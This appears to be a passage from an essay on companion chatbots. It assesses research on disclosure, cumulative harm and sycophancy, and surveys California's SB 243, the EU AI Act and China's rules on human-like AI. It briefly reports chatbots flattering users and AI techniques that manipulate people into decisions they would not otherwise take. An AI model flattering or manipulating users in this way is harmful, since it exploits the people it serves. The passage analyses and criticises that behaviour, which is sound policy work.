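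The criticism of disclosure is well founded, since a notice leaves the user to manage a risk that the company created. Harm creep has less support so far. If harm generally built up with use, Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot group should have diverged from the word-game group over three weeks. It did not, although ten minutes of paid use a day is a weak test. The claim that safety work strengthens attachment is also too broad. Reducing sycophancy is a technical adjustment, and in the experiments people were less eager to return to the version that did not flatter them. A company could be reluctant to make that change for the commercial reasons that Maeda and Buening describe, which supports their case for outside monitoring.

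Current law relies heavily on disclosure but goes further in places. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users they are dealing with an AI if a reasonable person could believe they were talking to a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm by leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means with no AI, with a different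 version of the same AI or with another source of advice. China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require providers to identify the service as AI and to guard against excessive dependence. The draft published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 included a reminder after two hours of continuous use.
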